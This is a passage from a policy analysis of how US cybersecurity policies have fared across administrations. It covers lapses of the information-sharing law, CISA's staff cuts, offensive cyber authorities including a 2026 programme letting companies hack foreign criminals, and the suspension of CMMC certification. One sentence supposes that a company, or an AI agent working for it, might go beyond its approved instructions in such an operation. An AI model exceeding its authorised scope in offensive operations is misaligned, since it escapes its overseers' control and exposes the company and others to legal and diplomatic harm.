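The law lapsed anyway, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions. The dates of the two lapses come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites CISA's guidance for companies.

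| Period | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | Funding bill with an extension failed in the Senate |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Stopgap funding bill |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Stopgap ran out |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Full-year spending act |
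| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Stopgap funding bill |

On 8 December 2026, three days before the latest deadline, House members of both parties introduced another stopgap bill, which would extend the cyber information-sharing law again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Repeals usually fail because the defenders of a law only have to block them. An expiry date gives that advantage to the law's opponents, because the law ends unless Congress renews it. Here one opponent was enough to block the renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, cancelled a committee session that was expected to take it up. When Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a ten-year extension by a quick voice vote, Paul objected.

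Paul objects mostly to CISA's work on disinformation under Biden, not to the law. The Biden administration said that work did not limit free speech and had ended anyway. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment that stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency. Both the House committee's bill and one of Peters's two bills would rename the law.

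Supporters therefore put extensions into funding bills, which Congress has to pass to keep the government open. This got the law past Paul but made its renewal depend on the larger dispute over funding. In September 2025 the House passed a funding bill that would have extended the law to 21 November. The bill failed in the Senate, the government shut down and the law expired with the funding. TSA's pipeline directives also have expiry dates, but TSA can renew those itself.

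The best chance of an extension to 2035 has been the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version includes a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension. If that fails, the prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to replace Paul as chair, co-sponsored Peters's ten-year extension. The change of party control may then help extend a law that the Republican White House also wants.

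### What companies lose in a lapse

Suppose a bank discovers that an attacker is using an internet address and passes the address to a rival bank. While the law is in force, it shields the bank from lawsuits over the disclosure, and sharing the address with a competitor does not violate antitrust law. If the bank also tells the government, the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request, and regulators cannot use it to punish the bank. In return, the bank must remove personal information not directly related to the threat before sharing anything.

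When the law lapses, the bank may often still share the address legally, but its lawyers have to check which other laws apply. Since 2015, 22 states have passed broad privacy laws, which may treat an internet address as personal data. Most of these laws have an exception for responding to security incidents, but California's covers only disclosures to law enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to consider suspending any sharing that might break such a law until Congress acted. Information companies shared before the lapse stays protected.

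A month into the first lapse, a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said that sharing with industry was "holding steady". A year later Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". Both men were describing organisations that already had agreements and habits of sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share, which would be hard to detect. The lapses probably did little immediate harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) suggests that the market for outside security services could collapse without the law, which seems too pessimistic.

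The February 2026 act also repaired some of the damage by renewing the law retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm's summary. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share information could not have known that Congress would do this.

One argument for expiry dates is that they make legislators review old laws. This law needs review because its definitions do not mention AI or clearly cover the computers that run physical equipment. The House committee's bill would have made modest updates, such as letting companies use AI to remove personal information. But the November 2025 extension left the text unchanged. Daniel wanted a medium-term renewal, partly to give Congress time for a proper revision.

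The effect of an expiry date also depends on what the law allows to continue after it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies, expired earlier in 2026. The programme has kept running because its yearly court approval lasts until March 2027. The information-sharing law has no similar provision for new activity after it expires.

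### CISA's staff and budget

CISA's own statute has no expiry date, and Congress has not repealed any of it since 2025. But the agency lost about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). Most left through buyouts and early retirement, and nearly all of its senior officials had left by the end of May. During the autumn shutdown DHS announced 176 more layoffs, most or all of them apparently at CISA. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) put those 176 at 7% of the agency's May workforce, which implies that it had about 2,500 people that month.

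The budget shows much less change, because Congress decides it:

| | Early 2025 | Request for 2026 | Budget for 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded positions | 3,732 | 2,649 | 3,732 | 2,865 |
| Total budget | about $2.9 billion | about $2.4 billion | about $2.9 billion | $2.49 billion |

The position counts for early 2025 and the 2026 request come from Federal News Network (2025), and those for the 2027 request come from AFCEA. The figures for the 2026 budget are calculated from the reductions AFCEA reported. Some reports put the proposed 2027 cut at $707 million instead of about $385 million, probably because the smaller figure subtracts funding for work that DHS is moving into CISA from another office.

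CISA had as many positions on paper in 2026 as before the departures, so the budget tables alone do not show the loss of staff. The administration could shrink the agency without Congress's agreement by encouraging people to leave and not replacing them.

The reasons for the cuts to CISA were partly political. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Trump still associated the agency with Chris Krebs, the director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. In its 2027 budget, the White House accused CISA of censorship and said the cuts would return it to its core mission of defending federal networks and coordinating with infrastructure operators.

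By then the administration had begun to reverse course. In the spring of 2026 CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, and in late June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 posts. "We are about half-staffed from what we need to be," Mullin said (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). In September, Andersen, by then the acting director, said that about 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances.

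Even 600 hires would replace well under two thirds of the people who left in early 2025, and the 2027 request would still abolish 867 positions. Filling a position is also easier than replacing an experienced adviser's knowledge of a region's water utilities, and the new staff will do somewhat different work. In *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, Geller (2026) reports that Andersen wanted generalists who could "pivot from day to day" instead of advisers who specialise in one sector.

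### Which of CISA's functions continued

CISA continued the work that Congress had described most specifically. It still issues binding directives to federal agencies, and it has sent the draft CIRCIA rule to OMB. Both tasks produce documents that people outside the agency are waiting for, and both need fewer staff than visiting thousands of utilities and local governments.

CISA's voluntary help declined more. The staff who left included the two officials who ran Secure by Design, a campaign to persuade software makers to build safer products. CISA reportedly cut its election unit, and it ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that runs a centre where state and local governments share threat data. DHS let several contracts lapse, which further reduced CISA's technical and outreach work. Daniel noticed fewer alerts from CISA and attributed this to lower staffing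 and funding.

Most of these activities have some basis in CISA's statute, which requires the agency to assist infrastructure operators and state governments. But the agency can meet that general duty with a great deal of assistance or very little. Falling short of it is also less public and embarrassing than missing a deadline, because no specific date marks when an agency began helping too few water utilities, for example.

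The 2027 budget request would go further. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would end CISA's work on election security and chemical plant safety, reduce its nationwide force of security advisers and cut training. MeriTalk reported that it would also remove 120 of the 145 positions in the division that runs voluntary partnerships. CISA said that cut would let it concentrate on its formal roles in coordinating infrastructure sectors, though it is hard to see how it could coordinate with companies without most of the staff who talk to them. These are proposals, and Congress resisted the previous year's.

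How much the cuts have weakened CISA's core work is uncertain. In an August 2026 letter asking GAO to investigate, Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) complained that "little is known" about the cuts' effect on the agency's programmes. Directives and rules are easy to see from outside, so they may make the agency look healthier than it is.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A body can also stop working when it loses its members. In Executive Order 14028, the 2021 order behind the software attestations, Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. Senior officials and experts from private companies would serve on it and investigate major cyber incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The board completed three investigations. In its last report, published in 2024, it blamed Microsoft's poor security for letting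 Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

Within days of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American telephone companies. DHS invited dismissed members to reapply, but by late 2025 it had not appointed a new board, and the Salt Typhoon investigation had ended without a report.

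The FBI continued its own work on Salt Typhoon with the phone companies, and a senior FBI official said the companies' cooperation had helped contain the hackers. The FBI's pursuit of intruders replaces only part of the board's work, which included publishing findings on what companies and agencies had done wrong so that others could avoid the same mistakes.

Trump has never revoked the part of the order that created the board, so the board is another clear case of hollowing out. The Biden administration had seen the weakness and promised in its 2023 strategy to work with Congress on a law to establish the board, but Congress did not pass one.

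A statute would have given the board a legal basis that a later administration could not erase, so a president who wanted it back would only have had to appoint people. It would not have guaranteed that the board had members or resources. Congress wrote the State Department's cyber bureau into law in 2022, but a reorganisation under Trump still scattered its experts across the department and took away resources. Congress also requires CISA to have a director, but in October 2025 Trump's nominee was still waiting for a Senate vote, and by November 2026 there was no nominee and the legal time limit on Andersen's acting role was running out, according to Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*.

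DHS also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which for nearly two decades had given companies a legal framework for confidential talks with the government. Infrastructure operators have since scaled back their contacts with federal officials for fear that sensitive company data could become public, according to *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025). By September 2026, CISA was setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry, so the council's work may return under another name (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

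### The Solarium scorecard

Ma and Montgomery's report is the closest thing to a running measure of how well American cyber policy lasts. They work for CSC 2.0, the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, where Montgomery was executive director. Each year CSC 2.0 grades the 82 recommendations the commission made in March 2020.

| Share of the 82 recommendations | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
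|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| Nearing implementation | 13.4% | 28% | 28% | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| On track | 43.9% | 26.8% | 22% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Progress limited | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Significant barriers | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The 2025 edition was the first of the five to find that the country had gone backward. The percentages imply that fully implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29. Ma and Montgomery write that nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations lost that status, though a net loss of ten out of 39 is slightly more than a quarter. The earlier claim that the government had adopted roughly 80% of the recommendations is based on the sum of the top two rows for 2024. For 2025, that sum is just under 70%.

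The project counts a recommendation as implemented if Congress has passed it, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken other "definitive action". This is close to the "still on the books" test. A net ten recommendations lost implemented status in a year when the administration mostly cut staff and closed offices, although on a strict reading almost none could have lost it without a repeal or a revocation. For example, the commission wanted Congress to strengthen CISA, and the 2025 notes on that item cover the White House's proposals to cut the agency's budget and workforce, and contracts that DHS let lapse. In August 2025, according to the notes, the Director of National Intelligence shut down the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which Biden had re-established.

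The graders seem to have taken working capacity into account, and Ma and Montgomery acknowledge that implementation "does not guarantee institutional durability". The 2025 figures are therefore more useful for judging durability than the written definitions suggest. However, they are less comparable with earlier years if the graders previously gave full marks as soon as a law passed. Some policies they marked complete in 2024 may already have been weak.

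A bigger limitation is that the project grades its own proposals, and nobody outside it checks the grades. A government that drops a recommendation because it disagrees with it scores as badly as one that neglects it. The project also has a stake in how readers respond, since the same report asks the administration and Congress to restore CISA's money and staff. The grading can be careless too. The report's text claims that more than three quarters of the commission's recommendations, counting 34 from later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but its own count gives 79 of 116, or 68%.

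Still, bias in favour of the proposals would not by itself explain the sudden fall, since the same project's scores had risen for four years. The commission was also bipartisan, and Ma and Montgomery praise what the administration has kept, such as the office of the National Cyber Director. Their 2025 grades cover only the first nine months of Trump's second term, so they do not reflect the March 2026 strategy or the plan to refill CISA's posts.

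## Offensive cyber operations across four administrations

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted a stronger CISA, and its leaders also wanted the military to have more freedom to disrupt foreign hackers. They have had more success with the second goal. Since 2018, presidents of both parties have let the military break into and disrupt computers abroad more readily than before. But presidents use classified memoranda to set the rules on who may approve an operation, and a successor can replace those memoranda in a day.

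### Who may approve an operation

In October 2012 Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, which replaced a 2004 directive. Under PPD-20, if Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, wanted to disable a server in Germany that Russian hackers had rented, it had to coordinate with the State Department, and the government generally needed Germany's consent. The president could make an exception on the advice of committees of senior officials from several agencies. He also had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, retaliation or serious harm to foreign relations. In an emergency the defence secretary could act without the presidential approval the directive otherwise required, but only if the action was limited, meant to be non-lethal and unlikely to have such consequences.

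These details are public because Edward Snowden leaked the directive and the Guardian published its full text. The privacy group EPIC (2013) reports that it had already requested the directive under freedom of information law, but the National Security Agency refused and the White House released only a summary.

Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is still secret. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in a 2020 speech that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. According to a member of the Joint Staff cited in *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022), whoever received this authority could make decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise have made. Some decisions would always stay with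 the president. In the German example, the defence secretary could probably have approved the operation.

Only press reports describe how far he could ignore other departments. According to a Washington Post story that Lin summarises, the Pentagon could override the State Department's objection without explaining why or telling the White House.

Biden's changes are also known mostly from press reports. Defense Daily's *Biden Review Of Cyber Offense Policy Examining Capabilities, Foreign Policy Fit* reported that Anne Neuberger, a senior White House official, had publicly confirmed a review of whether offensive operations fitted the administration's foreign policy goals. Citing unnamed officials, CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported in November 2022 that the Pentagon had kept key parts of its 2018 powers after a long fight with the State Department.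 The Pentagon would have to send the White House its plans well before an operation, and other agencies could object through a documented dispute process.

CyberScoop later corrected its article to say that Biden had received the revised memorandum but not yet signed it. There appears to be no public confirmation that he ever signed it. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, September 2026) refers to NSPM-13 "and successor policies", which suggests that a later version exists.

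PPD-20 counts as revoked, though Trump left it in place for more than a year after taking office. If the reports about Biden's version are right and he signed it, he narrowed NSPM-13. Public sources don't show whether Trump has changed the rules for the military again since 2025.

### What Congress added in 2018

Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 in August 2018, shortly before Trump adopted NSPM-13. The act classifies secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity". Operations that the government did not intend to acknowledge might otherwise have counted as covert action, which requires a written finding by the president and a report to the intelligence committees. The classification settled a legal dispute that could have slowed the military down and let the defence secretary order such operations without a finding.

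The act also covers sustained campaigns of cyberattacks on the United States by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. If the president or the defence secretary determines that one of these countries is conducting such a campaign, they may have Cyber Command disrupt it in foreign networks. Congress gave this permission in advance, so a president does not have to ask for it each time.

While Biden was reviewing NSPM-13, the co-chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission wrote to urge him to keep it. They cited the law's section on the four countries as evidence that Congress wanted the government to be more agile in offensive operations. But Congress had not specified how much the Pentagon must consult other departments, so Biden could add consultation without breaking the law.

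### Persistent engagement

Cyber Command adopted its doctrine of "persistent engagement" in 2018. Until then, American policy had mostly treated a cyber operation as a response to a serious attack. Under the new doctrine, the command stays in constant contact with hostile hackers and tries to disrupt them before they reach American targets. The Pentagon calls doing this in foreign networks "defend forward". In 2018, for example, Cyber Command disrupted internet access at a Russian company known for spreading disinformation around the 2016 election.

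The Biden administration kept the doctrine. A senior official told CyberScoop in 2022 that the administration had not changed its approach to offensive operations. At the time, Cyber Command was countering Russian hackers after the invasion of Ukraine. Biden's 2023 national strategy also praised defending forward.

Persistent engagement has also survived Trump's return. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2025, a senator still asked how Cyber Command would prepare its forces to conduct "persistent engagement". A year later Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, did not use the term in her written testimony but argued that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". General Joshua Rudd, Cyber Command's new chief, described daily contact with malicious hackers in his statement to senators (Rudd (2026)). Defense One (2026) reported in September that the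 Pentagon was about to release its first cyber strategy since 2023.

By these signs the doctrine has survived, though the military could still lose the capacity needed to carry it out. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Cyber Command has struggled to produce enough forces for its existing work and went nearly a year without a Senate-confirmed leader. It doubted that the command could support a war while running more of the separate campaigns the White House wants.

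The March 2026 national cyber strategy made offence its first pillar, "Shape Adversary Behavior" (Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues, 2026, *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that disrupting attackers was already a pillar of Biden's strategy and that the main difference was the confrontational tone. According to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, Trump also boasted of specific operations, including the one that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, whereas earlier administrations had kept largely quiet about such capabilities.

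### Private companies and the ban on hacking

The bigger change in 2026 was to the role of companies. In its strategy, the White House promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said soon afterwards that he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported. But on 12 August Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), that lets vetted American companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf.

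The companies would propose operations to a centre in the Department of Homeland Security. Two directors, one from that department and one from the Justice Department, would have to coordinate and approve the operation in writing before a company acted. The government may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would forfeit if it broke its contract.

Trump's memorandum defines a cyber operation's effects in almost the same words as Obama's directive, including the sequence "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction". The controls are different:

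| | PPD-20 (2012) | Programme for companies (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Federal agencies | Vetted companies under contract |
| Targets | Any foreign threat or target of national importance | Foreign criminal groups |
| Effects that officials may not approve themselves | Death, retaliation, or significant damage to property, foreign relations or the economy | Death, serious injury, or effects that amount to a use of force |
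| Consent of the country affected | Required, with exceptions | Not mentioned in the public text |

Under PPD-20, an operation that would seriously damage relations with Germany needed Obama's approval. Under the 2026 programme, two officials can approve the same operation if it is unlikely to hurt anyone or amount to a use of force. They must follow procedures for consulting other departments, including State, and a classified annex contains some of the details. Cooper and Chertoff observe that the first Trump administration scrapped a similar process along with PPD-20, so some of the consultation has returned.

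The programme excludes groups run by a foreign government, but officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Cooper and Chertoff think this rule may be aimed at criminal groups that act as proxies for hostile states. If so, companies could attack hackers whom a foreign government protects, and the risk of retaliation would be greater than the term "criminal groups" suggests.

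The main legal obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Tom Graves, then a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 to give companies a legal defence if they struck back at their attackers. Neither bill reached a floor vote (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A president cannot repeal the ban by memorandum, so Trump relies on an exemption for lawfully authorised activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a company that an agency hires. The exemption also does not protect companies from foreign hacking laws, and state prosecutors or people whose computers a company damages might still take the company to court.

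Companies therefore have to think about the next president as well as this one. A later administration could end the programme at once, and its Justice Department might read the exemption more narrowly. Written approval from federal officials would probably protect a company that had stayed within its instructions, but would protect it much less if the company, or an AI agent working for it, had gone beyond them.

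Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, objects to the programme's incentives and called it "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats". Companies would both identify targets and earn money from attacking them, though they need approval for each attack. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the government was recruiting people to run the programme but had not settled how to pay companies or protect them. The programme is too new to have survived a change of government.

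### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Offensive operations often depend on software flaws that the vendor does not know about. If the National Security Agency finds a flaw in a popular operating system, it can use the flaw to spy on a foreign government or report it so the vendor can fix it. Agencies make that choice through a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which they weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the damage that criminals or foreign spies could do if they found it too.

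The Obama administration ran the process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws largely in secret. In November 2017 the Trump White House published the process's charter and put the National Security Council in charge, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The process therefore survived one change of party and became more open. Congress has not written it into law, but since late 2019 has required annual reports on it, with a short public part. In early 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but did not publish how many it had withheld.

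Little is publicly known about the process since then. Trump cut the National Security Council's staff sharply in 2025, which may have left fewer people to run the reviews, but there is no public sign that he withdrew the charter. Outsiders cannot tell whether the process should be classed as "kept" or "hollowed out." If it was hollowed out, earlier fixes would remain in place, but agencies could keep new flaws secret for years without a review.

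### Why offence has lasted

Several features may explain why the policy of disrupting hackers abroad outlived the government that adopted it. Congress gave it a statutory basis, it costs no regulated industry money, it benefits a powerful agency, it is mostly secret, and it targets countries that both parties regard as adversaries. PPD-20 helps test these explanations because it had some of the same features and Trump still revoked it.

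Agreement on the adversaries helps explain why the aim has lasted. Sutton's 2026 testimony discusses the same four countries that Congress named in 2018. But Obama's officials also worried about those countries and chose a much slower approval process, so this agreement does not settle how much say the State Department should have.

Secrecy only partly explains why the policy survived, and its main effect is to make survival harder to measure. It helped NSPM-13 avoid early scrutiny, since Congress did not see the memorandum for over 17 months, as MeriTalk reported. After reading it, Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had pressed for access, said he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks. But secrecy did not keep PPD-20 in place, and the policy has continued even though Trump has advertised it.

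It probably matters more that no industry bears the burden of the policy. Software attestations placed burdens on American companies, and the liability proposal would have done so too, while Cyber Command's operations mostly burden foreigners and American diplomats. CyberScoop noted in August 2026 that there had been past reservations about private involvement in cyber offence, but the new programme is voluntary, so companies that share them can stay out. But PPD-20 placed no burden on industry either, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

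The remaining explanations are the statute and the agency. The statute removed doubts about the military's legal authority and gave the policy's defenders something to cite in 2022. It did not set the approval process, which has changed most. The Pentagon actively defended the policy. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, urged the White House not to change NSPM-13, and a source told CyberScoop that the command's successes against Russia had strengthened his case. The State Department had similar reasons to defend PPD-20, but it lost in 2018 and regained only part of its influence under Biden.

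Loosening the rules also carries less political risk than tightening them. When Biden reviewed NSPM-13, Mike Gallagher, the Republican co-chair of the Solarium Commission, warned that adding oversight during operations "risks undermining our national security". A president who restores a long approval process can expect blame for the next attack that a faster one might have stopped. The harm from a hasty operation is often secret and may appear only later, in relations with a country like Germany. If this is right, offensive cyber policy has lasted partly because its critics can rarely point to a visible failure. A badly handled operation by a private company could change that.

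## Rules that both parties kept: contractor standards, foreign suppliers and data transfers

Several other security policies have survived a change of party even though, unlike Cyber Command's operations, they cost American companies money. This may be because of policy feedback from firms that have already paid to comply, or because both parties fear the same foreign adversary and accept the cost.

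### Certifying defence contractors

Since 2017 the Defense Department has required contractors to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified, by following a NIST standard, SP 800-171. The standard includes requirements for staff training, two-factor login and risk monitoring. For eight years the government largely took contractors' word that they complied, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. In 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten were violating the standard.

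In 2019 the first Trump administration announced a remedy, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds checks to the NIST standard. Companies complained about its cost and complexity, and in 2021 the Biden administration cut its levels from five to three and, as PubKGroup reported, kept outside assessors for only some Level 2 companies. Level 1 covers companies that hold only routine contract information, and Level 2 covers those that handle CUI. Level 3, for high-priority programmes that skilled attackers are likely to target, adds further controls and a government assessment.

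The rollout then stood largely still until late 2024 while officials wrote the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. The rule that would put CMMC into contracts was still unfinished when Trump returned to office and ordered agencies to remove ten rules for every new one. Pentagon officials kept working on it anyway, with what one of them called "a hope and a prayer" in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). They finished it that year, and the department began a rollout in four yearly phases:

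| Phase | Start | Requirement | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment for many contracts involving CUI | Suspended |
| III | 10 November 2027 | Government assessment for Level 3 contracts | Suspended |
| IV | 10 November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

Under Phase II, assessors would have examined a company's policies and technical records, interviewed its employees and tested some of its security measures. A certificate would generally have lasted three years.

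### What certification costs, and who gains from it

Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of almost six because they count different things. The Pentagon put a small company's first Level 2 assessment at about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 goes to the assessors and the rest covers the company's own preparation and time. The Small Business Administration (SBA) put the total at up to $594,000, which includes the systems and staff a company needs to meet the standard. Contractors that handle CUI have been required to have those measures in place since 2017. Dropping the outside assessment would therefore save a company much of the $102,000, but it would save the cost of the systems and staff only if the company was not going to meet the standard.

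Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that 76,000 companies are expected to need outside assessments at $104,670 to $117,768 each, which implies a total of about $8 billion to $9 billion. Contractors can pass some of this cost on to the government, but those with fixed-price contracts have to build it into future bids, and newcomers have to pay before they have won any contracts.

When two machine shops want the same fixed-price contract and only one has paid for an assessment, requiring a certificate keeps the other from competing. If the Pentagon drops the requirement, the uncertified shop can bid lower because it has less money to recover. A shop therefore gains more from the rule after paying for certification than before, even if it fought the rule at first. Assessors also benefit from the rule because it created their business.

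### The pause of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later phases of CMMC, four months before outside assessments were due to spread through its contracts. In the announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), officials at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) blamed the programme for "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". Contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

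Contractors must still meet the NIST standard, assess themselves and submit their scores, and the government still checks some of them. A company that inflates its score also risks a claim under the False Claims Act. In June 2026 the contractor Logzone paid roughly $500,000 to settle allegations that it had reported a nearly perfect score, which a Pentagon audit had found wildly inaccurate (Washington Technology, *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not*, 2026).

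The SBA had spent months discussing the burden with the Pentagon. In *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension*, the law firm PilieroMazza counts itself among the industry partners that helped the SBA win the suspension. The complaints went beyond price, because large contractors were increasingly demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that did not handle CUI, in case they did later.

There were also doubts about whether there were enough assessors. In late 2025 the system had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, and GAO warned that the Pentagon had not shown that they could meet demand. *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?*, by Summit 7, a consultancy that sells CMMC services, calls the shortage a myth and counts enough assessors by April 2026 for roughly 255 teams. But each team would have had to assess about 100 companies a year to cover 76,000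 in three years, so the shortage was probably real, even if the phased schedule would have spread out the work.

In its *Statement on the Department of War’s Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements*, the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, responded to the pause by pointing to the nearly 2,000 contractors already certified at Level 2, 110 assessment organisations and more than 1,000 assessors. The Cyber AB's head, Matthew Travis, called a certificate a "compelling calling card" for winning subcontracts, according to Federal Publications Seminars' *CMMC Phase II Suspension*. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Suspends CMMC Third Party Certification, Orders 60-Day Review* describes the frustration of companies that had invested heavily and in good faith. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, argued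 against loosening the standard.

Policy feedback predicts this reaction, but the defenders were too few. Less than 3% of the companies that would have needed a certificate had one, and most of the others stood to gain from a delay. The Pentagon had phased the programme in to give contractors and assessors time to prepare, but this also gave opponents time to act while most companies had not yet invested in certification. A rule like this is probably weakest just before the deadline that makes most companies pay for certification.

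Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies said in September that more than half of respondents to the department's request for comments favoured a pause and some reform, DefenseScoop reported. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, counts 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and about not knowing which information they had to protect. The pause does little to solve these problems because the NIST standard still applies.

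Some critics want to ease the programme rather than end it. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to Pentagon experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). The Pentagon's task force has outlined several short- and medium-term steps, including clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower restart of Phase II (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*). By the end of October the Pentagon had approved none of them.

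CSIS recommends loans or grants for small firms, which Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer in some form. Subsidies would also create defenders of the certification requirement sooner, because more firms would have a certificate to protect. But a $50 million grant programme proposed for the 2027 defence bill would pay for fewer than 500 assessments, based on the Pentagon's cost estimate.

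The new administration kept and completed CMMC in 2025, then narrowed it in 2026. David Berteau, who used to run a contractors' association, said, "We are right where we were before we started." He has a point, because outside checks were the programme's main purpose.

### Sensitive data at the civilian agencies

The government has been trying to settle on one set of CUI rules for all contractors since 2010, when Obama ordered agencies to replace their many labels for sensitive material with a common system. Biden's officials published a draft contract rule in January 2025, and Trump's officials published a new draft in June 2026 as part of their overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that procurement lawyers expected a final rule possibly by the end of the year,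 and probably before Trump's term ends.

Under the draft, contractors at most civilian agencies would have to meet SP 800-171 and report unauthorised access to CUI within 72 hours of discovering it. The 2025 version gave them eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Officials chose 72 hours to match CIRCIA. The Aerospace Industries Association still asked for 30 days, and the Chamber of Commerce objected that contractors would have to report to a separate contact at each agency instead of one central office.

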